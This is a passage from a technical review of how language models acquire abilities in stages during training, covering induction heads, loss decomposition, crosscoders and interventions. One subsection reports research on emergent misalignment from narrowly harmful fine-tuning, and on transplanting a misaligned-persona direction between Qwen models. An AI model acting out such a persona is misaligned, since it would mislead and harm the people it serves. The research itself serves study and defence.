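Edelman and colleagues measured how far the network's predicted probabilities were from those of each strategy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. A two-layer transformer began by giving every symbol equal probability. Its predictions then came close to those of single-symbol counting, stayed there for a long time, and quickly switched to those of pair counting. Training runs with ten different seeds went through these stages in the same order but switched at different times. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous symbol and the second to symbols that had followed earlier copies of the current one, as an induction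 head does. One-layer networks never progressed beyond single-symbol counting, even with eight times as much training. When each symbol depended on the previous two, the network went through four stages, the last of which used triples.

This comparison is a stricter test than the Alchemy factors because each strategy specifies a probability for every symbol after every sequence, so a network's predictions can differ from it in many places. But the researchers chose which strategies to include, and the comparison would not distinguish a listed strategy from a different procedure with nearly the same predictions.

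The single-symbol stage was probably unnecessary and slowed learning. Edelman and colleagues trained networks on sequences in which all symbols were equally common overall, so counting single symbols was useless. These networks learned to count pairs much sooner, without the long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. A network can therefore pass through a stage in which it learns something that the final solution doesn't need, and this can delay that solution.

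Their analysis of a simplified model suggests why the better strategy comes late. The first layer gets almost no useful training signal for looking one symbol back until the second layer has begun to match the current symbol with earlier copies. The evidence that the second layer learns first was less clear in the full transformers.

### Applying the method to language models

Gopalani and Hu looked for the same plateau symptoms in real language models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the similarity of internal activity across output positions rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps, and many answers consisted of one repeated token. In OLMo-2 with 7 billion weights, the similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These results show that large models go through a similar repetitive phase at the start of training. They don't show that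 this phase is connected to learning any particular skill, and they aren't evidence about the jumps that occur much later.

Edelman and colleagues ask whether simple but incomplete solutions also speed up or slow down the learning of complex ones in natural language. Their networks saw new random sequences throughout training, and *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies this assumption of unlimited data as a limitation of their work.

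A tester can split accuracy into factors for a model of any size, as long as the tester can check the events involved. On a multiple-choice exam with four options, accuracy is the probability that the model replies with a valid option, times the probability that a valid reply is correct. A change in the first factor alone is enough to separate the two clusters of scores that Zhao and colleagues found on MMLU. Dividing the second factor further is much harder, because an exam question has no underlying cube from which a tester could work out which partial answers to look for.

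## Internal features tracked through language-model training

In Alchemy and modular addition, researchers knew the parts of the task before training began and could look for each one. Nobody has a list of the parts to look for in ordinary text. To attribute a stage of language-model training to something the model learned, a researcher first has to find out what changed, and then recognize it in checkpoints where it was weaker or took a different form.

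Researchers can look for examples on which the model's predictions improve together, or for recurring patterns in its internal activity. Either way, they usually name what they find afterwards, and it is easy to come up with a plausible name.

### Splitting the loss by direction

A model's average loss can fall smoothly while individual skills improve suddenly, as in the quantization model, so it helps to track the loss on each token separately. Even that may not be enough, because one token can depend on several skills learned at different times. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) therefore also split each token's loss according to how the weights moved, using a method they call Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

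All the weights move at once between two checkpoints, but the movement is a sum of movements along separate directions, just as a walk north-east combines a walk north with a walk east. For a small movement, the change in loss on one token is approximately

change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss along the direction) × (distance moved along it)

POLCA adds a correction for curvature. If the slope of a token's loss is −2 along one direction and +1.5 along another, and the weights move 0.1 along both, the contributions are −0.20 and +0.15. The loss then falls by only 0.05, although the first direction alone would have lowered it by 0.20. Adding up a direction's contributions over training gives its learning curve.

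Kangaslahti and colleagues used directions along which the overall loss curved most sharply at some checkpoint, and discarded those along which the loss rose on average. A clustering algorithm with no information about skills then grouped tokens whose curves had similar shapes.

One test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely recovered the digit positions, which the network learned at different times, but did not recover carrying. In the best cluster, 51 percent of the tokens involved a carry. A cluster that ignored carrying would have a similar share, because a carry reaches the hundreds digit in 49.5 percent of random additions. The best cluster was 97 percent carries with POLCA and 79 percent with an older method that splits the loss by single weights.

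These figures describe the purest cluster, which the researchers could identify only because they knew which tokens involved a carry. Kangaslahti and colleagues also report that 36 percent of POLCA's clusters had a "hidden breakthrough" after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened, and that no cluster of ordinary loss curves did. They date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most. Even a gentle curve has such a point, so a cluster can count as having a late breakthrough without changing abruptly, although some of the plotted curves do change suddenly. A drop in loss along one direction may not improve the model's predictions, because movement along other directions can cancel it.

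In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, 22 of 26 usable directions had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. One cluster, for instance, contained predictions of "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. The researchers chose the final labels by hand and had no known list of skills to compare the clusters with. A test on random groups of tokens would help show how often a simple label fits by chance. POLCA also requires closely spaced checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations, and its inventors have tried it only on small models.

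### Phrases the model has and has not seen

In grokking experiments, researchers choose which equations the network trains on and which to withhold. Language models train on running text, with no matching set of withheld questions. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) constructed such a split afterwards in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*.

The researchers trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them on BLiMP, a collection of 67 grammar tests. Each question is a pair of sentences, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", and the model is right if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. For each pair, they identified the short phrase that contains the error and the words needed to recognize it, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". They counted the pair as exposed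 if either version of the phrase occurred word for word in the training text.

The lag is the number of steps between accuracy reaching 80 percent on exposed pairs and reaching 80 percent on unexposed pairs. In three runs of the 60-million-weight model, it ranged from 100 to 900 steps across five grammatical phenomena. As a control, Muckatira and colleagues randomly divided the pairs 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same, and counted how many splits had a lag at least as long as the observed one. In 8 of the 14 runs they could evaluate, no random split did.

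Muckatira and colleagues selected the five phenomena by excluding tests that the model learned too early or never mastered, tests without a usable phrase, tests with fewer than 100 exposed pairs, and tests on which unexposed pairs never reached 80 percent. Six tests remained, but the researchers left one out of the main analysis because its lag was not significant. This was another test of agreement between determiners and nouns, and its lag was zero in every run. The lag therefore appeared in five of six eligible tests, and any estimate of how common the effect is should include all six.

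Exposed pairs may also be easier for reasons other than exposure. A phrase that occurs in the training text probably contains more common words than one that doesn't, and random splits don't control for this. Comparing exposed and unexposed pairs with equally common words would be a stronger test. Exposure is also measured over all 2,000 steps, so a phrase could first appear in training after the model had begun to answer the question correctly.

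One curve can lag behind another without a jump in either. On the test with "this sketch", overall accuracy rose from 28 percent at step 300 to 44 percent at step 400, 70 percent at step 500 and 72 percent at step 600, and it rose further later in training. The difference in log probability between the two sentences changed over the same period, so right-or-wrong scoring alone doesn't explain the improvement.

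On most tests, the smallest model reached the threshold on unexposed pairs before the largest one did. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may force a small model to find general patterns sooner. But they trained the largest model with half the learning rate, which alone could have slowed it down.

Some attention heads changed around the time the model began to generalize. In the test with "this sketch", the share of one early-layer head's attention going from the noun to the determiner rose by about 80 percentage points, the largest increase among 64 heads. This head is a candidate mechanism for the improvement, but the researchers did not disable it, so they have no evidence that the improvement depended on it.

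### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Another approach uses the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each token. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild this list by adding up a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction in the activity and a candidate feature. If researchers build separate dictionaries for two checkpoints, the dictionaries don't show which entries correspond to each other.

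A crosscoder solves this by learning a single dictionary for all the checkpoints. For input *x* at checkpoint *t*,

activity ≈ *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁(*t*) + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂(*t*) + … + a constant

Here *fᵢ*(*x*) is how strongly feature *i* responds to the input *x*, and this value is the same for every checkpoint. The vector *dᵢ*(*t*) is the feature's direction at checkpoint *t*, and its length indicates how strongly the feature is present there. If the lengths at four checkpoints are 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1, the feature mostly formed between the second and the third.

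In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. During the first steps, the models learned how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. The loss fell quickly, but few new features formed. Most features began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and others gradually. The checkpoints on either side of step 1,000 are at steps 512 and 2,000, so these changes cannot be dated precisely.

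Ge and colleagues also checked whether a direction's length is a fair measure of a feature's presence. They trained separate classifiers to detect each feature in each checkpoint's activity. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the length, so features with longer directions tended to be easier to detect.

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for continuing a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Barez and colleagues report that induction heads, which also continue repeated sequences, formed in other models after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, an amount Pythia reaches by step 2,500. The date of an acquisition may therefore depend on whether researchers track heads or features.

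To connect features to an ability, Ge and colleagues used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with a noun several words back. Features for plural nouns formed first, and features marking the intervening phrase or its end formed later. At different times, each of three later features contributed most to the right answer. Removing a few dozen features disrupted the ability, and a few dozen were enough to restore it with all the others removed.

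Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, proposed a score for when a feature matters to a task. They estimated how far setting the feature to zero would shift the model from the right verb towards the wrong one, then compared the size of this effect across checkpoints:

score at a checkpoint = |effect at that checkpoint| / sum of |effect| over all checkpoints compared

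A feature with effects of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 gets scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Because the formula ignores signs, effects of +0.3 and −0.3 count the same, even though the feature helps in one case and hurts in the other. The effects are also estimated from gradients, not measured by removing the feature.

In a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50 percent to more than 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Pythia reads about 2 million tokens per step, so the rise took place between roughly steps 64 and 2,000, when Ge and colleagues saw most features begin to form. Because so many features were forming at once, timing alone isn't enough to identify which ones caused the jump in accuracy.

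The features also kept changing after accuracy levelled off. Bayazit and colleagues found that some early features responded to particular words, such as "man". Other features, including one for prepositions, became important to the task only between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. In the multilingual model BLOOM, detectors shared between languages replaced some detectors for a single language. A new feature can therefore replace or refine part of a mechanism without any jump in the score.

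In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used sparse autoencoders to track features across checkpoints, layers and model sizes. They report clear thresholds in training time and model size at which features for particular concepts emerge. These thresholds depend partly on how strong a feature must be before researchers count it as present, so the full curve of a feature's strength is more informative than the point at which it first appears.

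### Changes in how many weights matter

The local learning coefficient measures how much the loss restricts the weights around a given setting. It gives a single number for the whole network, whereas dictionaries divide a model into thousands of parts.

As *ε* shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most *ε* higher shrinks roughly as *ε* to the power *λ*, where *λ* is the coefficient. If there is one weight *w* and the loss is *w*², these settings span a width of 2√*ε*, so *λ* is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, which is flatter near zero, *λ* is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to *λ*. A lower coefficient means that more changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same, a property called degeneracy.

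Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient by making small random changes to the weights, favouring those that keep the loss low, and measuring how much the loss rose on average. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly stopped rising or falling. In a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights, they found five stages:

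| Steps | Change found in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | Uses positions and learns common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads develop |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Unlike the progress measures for modular addition, the coefficient can be used without first guessing what the model will learn. But researchers still have to interpret each stage after finding it, and the last stage has no known counterpart in behaviour or mechanism. A stage can also contain separate developments. The heads that later formed the copying circuit began to exchange information during the second stage, before their attention patterns visibly changed.

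Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages with other random seeds. They leave showing that changes in degeneracy cause changes in the model to future work, although the paper's title suggests that they do. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, but they estimated it throughout training, when the network usually isn't at one.

A later version of the method comes closer to attribution. According to Barez and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated the coefficient for single attention heads. Heads with the same function had similar curves, and the analysis revealed a previously undescribed circuit for common token sequences. Researchers have so far demonstrated this only on toy models.

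### A recall circuit that forms before the facts

The best evidence that a plateau prepares a model for what it learns next comes from a study using invented facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) generated biographies of fictional people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the model on new wordings of these facts, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorized sentence.

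Researchers can calculate the loss of a model that predicts people's employers only from how common each employer is. With 200 equally common employers, for example, the loss would be log 200, or about 5.3. A transformer with 44 million weights, not counting its token embeddings, quickly reached the corresponding loss for this dataset and stayed there for a time. Its loss then fell as it learned facts about individuals. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

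To recall an attribute, the model has to use the person's name. If it doesn't yet attend to the name, training it to predict the employer mostly changes how it processes irrelevant words. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training a new model while replacing its attention patterns with those of a saved checkpoint from another run. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau removed the plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than untrained ones, because the model that supplied them had learned to attend to the type of attribute instead of the name.

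This experiment, like the similar one by Gopalani and Hu, shows that attention was the bottleneck. It also shows that the model learned how to look up a person during the plateau and stored most of the facts afterwards, two acquisitions that the curve combines. Because the researchers replaced all the attention patterns, the experiment doesn't identify which heads were responsible. They also observed that attention to names increased during the plateau, which fits the explanation.

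The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared in the training data more often than others, probably because the model could develop its lookup circuit on the common people and then use it for the rest. Zucchet and colleagues also found that as soon as the model began to learn facts about people it had seen, it became overconfident about people it had not.

### Sudden changes during fine-tuning

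Stages can also occur after pretraining. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples makes a model misbehave in many other situations. Arnold and Lörch, in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, look for rapid transitions during such fine-tuning. They measure how much the distribution of the model's outputs changes, and they use another language model to score the outputs on properties described in plain English. They call these properties order parameters, after the quantities physicists use to distinguish phases of matter.

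The statistical measure and the score for harmful intentions are both useful, because a model's outputs can change suddenly without a change in alignment. If a model begins to write much shorter answers, the statistical measure will change sharply, while the score for harmful intentions may stay the same. Neither measure shows whether the fine-tuning created a new internal feature.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a direction in the activity of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B that corresponds to a misaligned persona. They transplanted it into another model that shared only its pretraining with the first, and the second model also became broadly misaligned, at a rate of 2.8 percent. Whether fine-tuning used the direction depended on the method.

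The direction worked in a model that had not had the same fine-tuning, which suggests that pretraining had already produced much of what the direction acts on. If so, a transition during fine-tuning may mark when the model began using a persona it already had, much as a new prompt can bring out an existing ability. Testing the direction in the pretrained model and at every fine-tuning checkpoint would show what fine-tuning added.

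### Obstacles to naming what was learned

To find out whether a model represents a property, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the model's internal activity. A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information. Muckatira and colleagues checked whether a single direction in that activity separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For irregular past participles, it did early in training, but accuracy on unexposed pairs typically didn't reach 80 percent until around step 1,000. For one kind of subject–verb agreement, separation stayed closer to chance even though the model eventually chose the grammatical sentence in up to 91 percent of pairs. Dating these acquisitions with a probe could have placed the first too early and missed the second.

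Training the same probe on randomly assigned labels shows how much of its success comes from the probe itself. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to remove or strengthen the direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues warn that such a change can occur through unintended pathways, so it shows that the direction influences behaviour but not how.

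Interpretable features can also exist before any learning. Ge and colleagues found features present at random initialization, including most of those in the first two layers of the smaller Pythia model. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) identified about 50 features in each of two Pythia models that lasted through most of training. About a third of these were already weakly active at step 0. This can happen because even random weights give each token its own pattern of activity, and a dictionary can pick out a pattern that belongs to one word. Researchers can control for this by running the same analysis on the untrained network and counting only features that training added or strengthened.

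The direction that represents a feature also changes during training. For most features in the smaller Pythia model, the directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular, and they kept rotating afterwards, but more slowly. A probe for the final direction would therefore detect little in an early checkpoint, even if the feature was there. A crosscoder allows for this by giving each feature a separate direction at every checkpoint. Stecher and colleagues instead built a separate dictionary for each of seven checkpoints and matched features that responded to the same tokens.

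With this method, the researchers found that the text that activated the lasting features was largely settled by step 1,000, long before the features' directions were. They then replaced the directions of 51 features in the finished smaller model with their directions from step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features (0.90). The early features responded to much the same text as the final ones, but the finished model could not use them in their early form. Researchers who date a feature should therefore measure both what it responds to and what effect it has.

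Tigges and colleagues (2024), cited by Barez and colleagues, found that the components carrying out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists. Similarly, different features handled subject–verb agreement at different stages of training. Researchers who remove components only from the finished model could therefore attribute the original jump to a component that took over later. This is another reason to intervene at the checkpoints around the jump.

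Removing parts one at a time can also be misleading, because others may compensate. When Stecher and colleagues removed single features, broad and narrow ones seemed equally important. But when they removed groups of features from the smaller model, the loss rose by 0.90 without the 51 lasting features, by 0.57 without 49 similar but shorter-lived ones, and not at all without 52 narrow ones. The uncertainty ranges of the first two figures overlap. In the larger model, the lasting features were clearly the most important, with a rise of 0.52 against 0.14 for the shorter-lived ones, but the narrow features mattered more than the shorter-lived ones.

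An ability can fade while training continues, so measurements that stop at a peak can record an acquisition that doesn't last. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Singh and colleagues (2023) in which networks learned to use examples in their input but later came to rely on answers stored in their weights, while the training loss was still falling. In Muckatira and colleagues' training runs, accuracy on one test of superlative quantifiers (expressions such as "at least") rose from 38 percent to a peak of 93.5 percent, then averaged 64 percent over the last 400 steps.

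Testing therefore has to continue well beyond the jump, with several seeds to show whether the decline is systematic. Different prompts or brief fine-tuning can help show whether the model has lost the ability or is only failing to express it. The test questions also need to vary, because a test limited to typical inputs can miss a loss. Hoogland and colleagues trained a second network to infer a linear rule from examples in its input, and in the later stages it kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on unusually large ones.

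## Interventions on the suspected mechanism

A mechanism that forms just as a score jumps may have caused the jump, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Many other parts of the network may change at the same time, and a single earlier change could produce both the mechanism and the jump.

Removing the mechanism from the finished model isn't conclusive, because a part's role can change during training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, give an example from indirect object identification, a task in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At step 2,000, a Pythia model with 160 million weights preferred the repeated name, choosing correctly between the two names only 32 percent of the time. Replacing its internal activity at the second "John" with random numbers made it favour "Mary" on average. In the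 finished model, which had learned the task, the same replacement destroyed the correct preference.

Ablation could also make a useless structure look essential. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) describe how a structure may lose its function early in training, as the human tailbone did in evolution, yet stay so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage.

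A stronger test is to change the training so that the mechanism forms earlier, later or never, and see whether the jump also shifts or disappears. If the ability appears at the usual time without the mechanism, the network didn't need the mechanism to acquire it. The change has to be specific, since anything that slows learning in general will delay both. Freezing whole layers, as in the Alchemy experiments, is much less specific than biasing attention towards particular positions, as Gopalani and Hu did.

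### Making induction heads easier to form

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). In the text A B C A B, an induction head has to attend from the second B to C. How strongly a head attends to an earlier token depends on how well a query, computed from the current token, matches a key computed from the earlier one. C's key normally contains information only about C, so the induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that records which token came before C. A standard transformer therefore needs at least two layers to form an induction head.

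To measure how much a model benefits from earlier text, the team subtracted the model's average loss at the 50th token from its average loss at the 500th. If those losses are 3.4 and 3.0, the score is −0.4, which means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this drop in loss was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion training tokens, reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed over the same period. One-layer models formed no induction heads and never benefited much from context.

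The models' mistakes also suggested that they were copying earlier text. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier. But they became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". A general improvement in prediction wouldn't explain that error.

Olsson and colleagues still saw room for a common cause. The models might have learned in this window to pass information between layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. To test the link more directly, they mixed each token's key with the key of the token before it:

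new key of token *j* = *σ* × (key of token *j*) + (1 − *σ*) × (key of token *j* − 1)

Training sets *σ*, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. With this "smeared key", C's key can also contain B, so a head can find C without relying on another layer. If induction heads produce the benefit from context, one-layer models should now acquire it and deeper models should acquire it sooner, and both happened.

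The smeared key gives every head information about the previous token, so it could also help mechanisms other than induction. A good control for one-layer models would mix the previous token into what a head copies instead of into the key it searches by. This would add the same information without making an induction head possible. Olsson and colleagues rated the smeared-key evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where the mechanism might also change later in training.

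More recent work changed the training data instead of the architecture. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training text contributed to forming particular heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. They then retrained the models through the critical period. When they blocked learning from the most influential texts, at most 10 percent of the total, induction heads formed later or more weakly. Repeating those texts made the heads form sooner, while removing or repeating random texts had little effect. Many of the influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code.

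The models' ability to learn from context rose and fell with the induction heads, which Chen, Luo and Pan regard as direct causal evidence of a link. But repetitive text trains the whole network, so it could also improve the use of context through other parts. The smeared key is more specific to induction heads. The data experiment has the better control, because the random texts show that the effect didn't come just from the amount of training.

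### Suppressing syntactic attention

Chen and colleagues studied BERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words. Some of its attention heads come to focus on grammatically related words. For example, to fill in "nests" after "builds ugly", one head might attend to the verb and another to the adjective. This syntactic attention appeared abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Accuracy on the BLiMP grammar tests began to rise sharply soon afterwards.

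To find out whether the attention mattered, they added a term to the training objective:

total loss = prediction loss + *λ* × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive *λ* penalizes syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
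| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither syntactic attention nor grammar scores clearly jumped. The rewarded models had even higher prediction loss, but their grammar scores didn't suffer. This is evidence against the objection that the jumps were missing because the penalty made the model worse at everything, which could have happened because "builds" and "ugly" also help to predict "nests" for reasons other than grammar.

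Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical abilities, but the scores support a weaker claim. Guessing gives 50 percent on BLiMP, and models penalized for syntactic attention kept about 70 percent of the normal models' advantage over that baseline. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalized models eventually learned other ways to represent some of what they needed. Rewarding syntactic attention also did not improve the final grammar score.

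The effect of an intervention also depends on when it ends. Briefly penalizing syntactic attention made it appear sooner and more strongly once the penalty was removed, but prolonged suppression prevented the later jump. Models without syntactic attention began to improve by another strategy at around step 6,000, and those released from the penalty during that transition ended up worst. Researchers who lifted the penalty at only one arbitrary step could therefore have concluded that syntactic attention was helpful, harmful or irrelevant.

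### Holding parts fixed during training

Blocking a whole mechanism doesn't explain why it forms suddenly. To study this, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, supplied some of the mechanism's parts ready-made and let the network learn the rest. Their two-layer transformer received two labeled handwritten characters, then a third character of the same kind as one of them, and had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random between examples, so the network couldn't memorize which label went with which character. Accuracy stayed at 50 percent while the network chose at random between the two labels shown, then rose to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

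Ablating single heads was misleading here because the heads could compensate for one another. Removing the strongest of the eight heads in the second layer lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other head made almost no difference. Yet the model reached 98 percent accuracy with only the strongest head, and also with only the other seven.

The researchers then used a technique they call clamping, in which they replaced chosen internal values with the correct ones at every training step while the rest of the network continued to learn. Suppose three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* all start at 0.01 and their product should be 1. The training signal for *a* is roughly *b* × *c*, or 0.0001, so *a* barely changes at first. If *b* and *c* are held at 1, the signal for *a* is nearly 1 from the start, and *a* improves without a plateau.

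An induction circuit has three such parts: providing information about the previous token, matching the current item with an earlier one, and copying the label. Clamping different parts gave these learning curves:

| Supplied by the researchers | Left to learn | Learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three parts | Plateau, then a transition of about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token information | Matching and copying | Sharper transition, about 75,000 iterations |
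| Copying | Previous-token information and matching | Short plateau, then a transition of about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token information and matching | Copying | Smooth |
| Previous-token information and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |

The jump came from parts that depended on one another. The network could learn each part gradually when the others were in place. Barez and colleagues instead attribute the sharpness in these experiments to the summed contributions of many heads. Summation can't be the whole explanation, because the transition also occurred when only one head in the second layer was active.

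Clamping also showed why the timing of the jump changed. Adding more kinds of character delayed it because the network took longer to learn matching, and adding more labels delayed it because the network took longer to learn copying.

Saved checkpoints from ordinary training would not have revealed this. When Singh and colleagues supplied the correct values only while testing such checkpoints, even copying seemed to appear in a jump, because during training it had depended on the unfinished parts. Clamping works only if researchers know the correct internal values at every step. Singh and colleagues knew them for this task, on which a full training run took about seven minutes on a laptop, but nobody knows them for most skills of a language model.

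### Attention patterns moved across a jump

Baherwani and colleagues applied part of this approach to real language models, using the fifty Pythia runs with 14 to 410 million weights. They tested four abilities with one prompt each: repeating a string of numbers, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying the indirect object.

They define the point of emergence as the first training step at which the correct next token is more probable than any other:

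smallest *t* such that argmax*ᵧ* *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*) = *y*\*

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*\* is the correct token, and argmax picks the most probable token. A binary search finds this point with about eight tests instead of 154. This requires that a model never loses the ability after gaining it, which they checked. The exact step lies between two checkpoints, so they record the midpoint. For example, if a model fails at step 20,000 and first succeeds at the next checkpoint, step 21,000, they record 20,500.

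The probability of the correct token stayed very low up to the checkpoint before emergence and was far higher at the next one, so the all-or-nothing definition of emergence did not create the jump.

To see what had changed, the team copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. A head's output is its attention pattern *S*, which determines how much it takes from each token, multiplied by its values *V*, which determine what it takes, so a patched head combined the later pattern with the earlier values. The team first patched one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much the probability of the correct token rose. They left out heads that had only shifted attention to the first token, which is common in transformers and usually has little to do with the task. Patching the top 16 together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and patching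 fewer recovered less.

On the number string, two of these heads had changed from nearly even attention to recognizable patterns, one focused on the previous token and the other on the token to copy. Apart from the patched patterns, the model was the same as before the jump. The earlier model could therefore already turn the right attention into the right answer, which is copying in the terms of Singh's experiment, but it could not yet do the matching needed to attend to the right tokens.

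This still only tests two checkpoints and does not intervene on how the patterns formed. To intervene on that, the team used artificial tasks in which they knew the correct pattern. In the linear-map task, a model reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more. Each new bit depends on three of the input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each row of a matrix *A* records which three input bits determine one new bit, so the correct output for input *x* is *Ax* mod 2.

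The total loss fell in a series of abrupt drops. When the researchers separated the loss by output bit, they found that each drop occurred as the model learned one row of the matrix. Around one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads shifted from spreading their attention almost evenly to attending to the three positions relevant to that row. The order in which the model learned the rows varied between seeds. Each stage here corresponds to one identifiable thing learned, which researchers can rarely establish in a language model.

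Adding a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions removed the plateaus, and the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version, where each bit depended on eight others, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus but succeeded in under 1,000 steps with it.

In their second task, each cell in a row changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The pattern is equally simple at every row length, but longer rows produced much longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the model learned nothing in 10,000 steps. With the attention bonus, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every length. The obstacle was therefore finding the relevant cells in a long input.

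In both tasks the model can find the right places to attend by position alone, but an induction head has to find them by content. Baherwani and colleagues caution that content-based patterns may behave differently. The artificial tasks show that learning where to attend can produce jumps, and the patching shows that attention limited the Pythia models just before their jumps. Neither experiment tested whether changing when an attention pattern forms in Pythia also changes when the ability appears.

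### What further controls would add

The team chose the 16 heads by their effect on one prompt and then measured the recovery on the same prompt, which can inflate the result. Pythia's 410-million-weight model has 384 heads. If patching each one changed the score by a random amount, the 16 largest changes would still average more than two standard deviations above zero. The recognizable patterns in some of the chosen heads make it unlikely that the whole effect is due to chance, but they don't show how much of the recovery is due to chance.

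For the copying task in the largest model, the sets of 16 heads chosen on two prompts shared about six heads on average, compared with one or two for random sets. Some heads therefore matter for the task in general, but most of each set was specific to its prompt. Choosing the heads on some prompts and patching them on others would show how much of the recovery remains.

Patching 16 random heads would be another useful control. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar comparison using ablation. Removing all the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights reduced their predictions of artificial sequences to chance level, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

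Comparison with random heads is a weak test, however. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that removing the top induction head harmed copying more than removing random heads did in three small models, including two Pythia models. But removing the feedforward block in the same layer harmed copying at least as much. To show that attention specifically was the bottleneck before a jump, researchers would also have to patch in the feedforward blocks from the later checkpoint and find that this recovers less performance than patching in attention does.

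The gaps between checkpoints are another limit. Pythia trains on about 2 billion tokens in the 1,000 steps between checkpoints, nearly as many as in the window when Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. A rise spread over several hundred steps would look instantaneous, and nobody could tell whether the attention pattern or the ability came first.

Dahiya and Blondin addressed several of these problems in their study of indirect objects. They trained an additional Pythia model, saving a checkpoint every 50 steps around the period when it preferred the wrong name. They selected heads that seemed to promote that name, then tested the same selection on new names and sentences. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages from other prompts raised the typical odds of the correct name over the repeated one by a factor of 2.2 in the official 160-million-weight model and 1.2 to 1.5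 in three others. Because the replacement was an average over many names, it couldn't have raised the odds by inserting a particular competing name.

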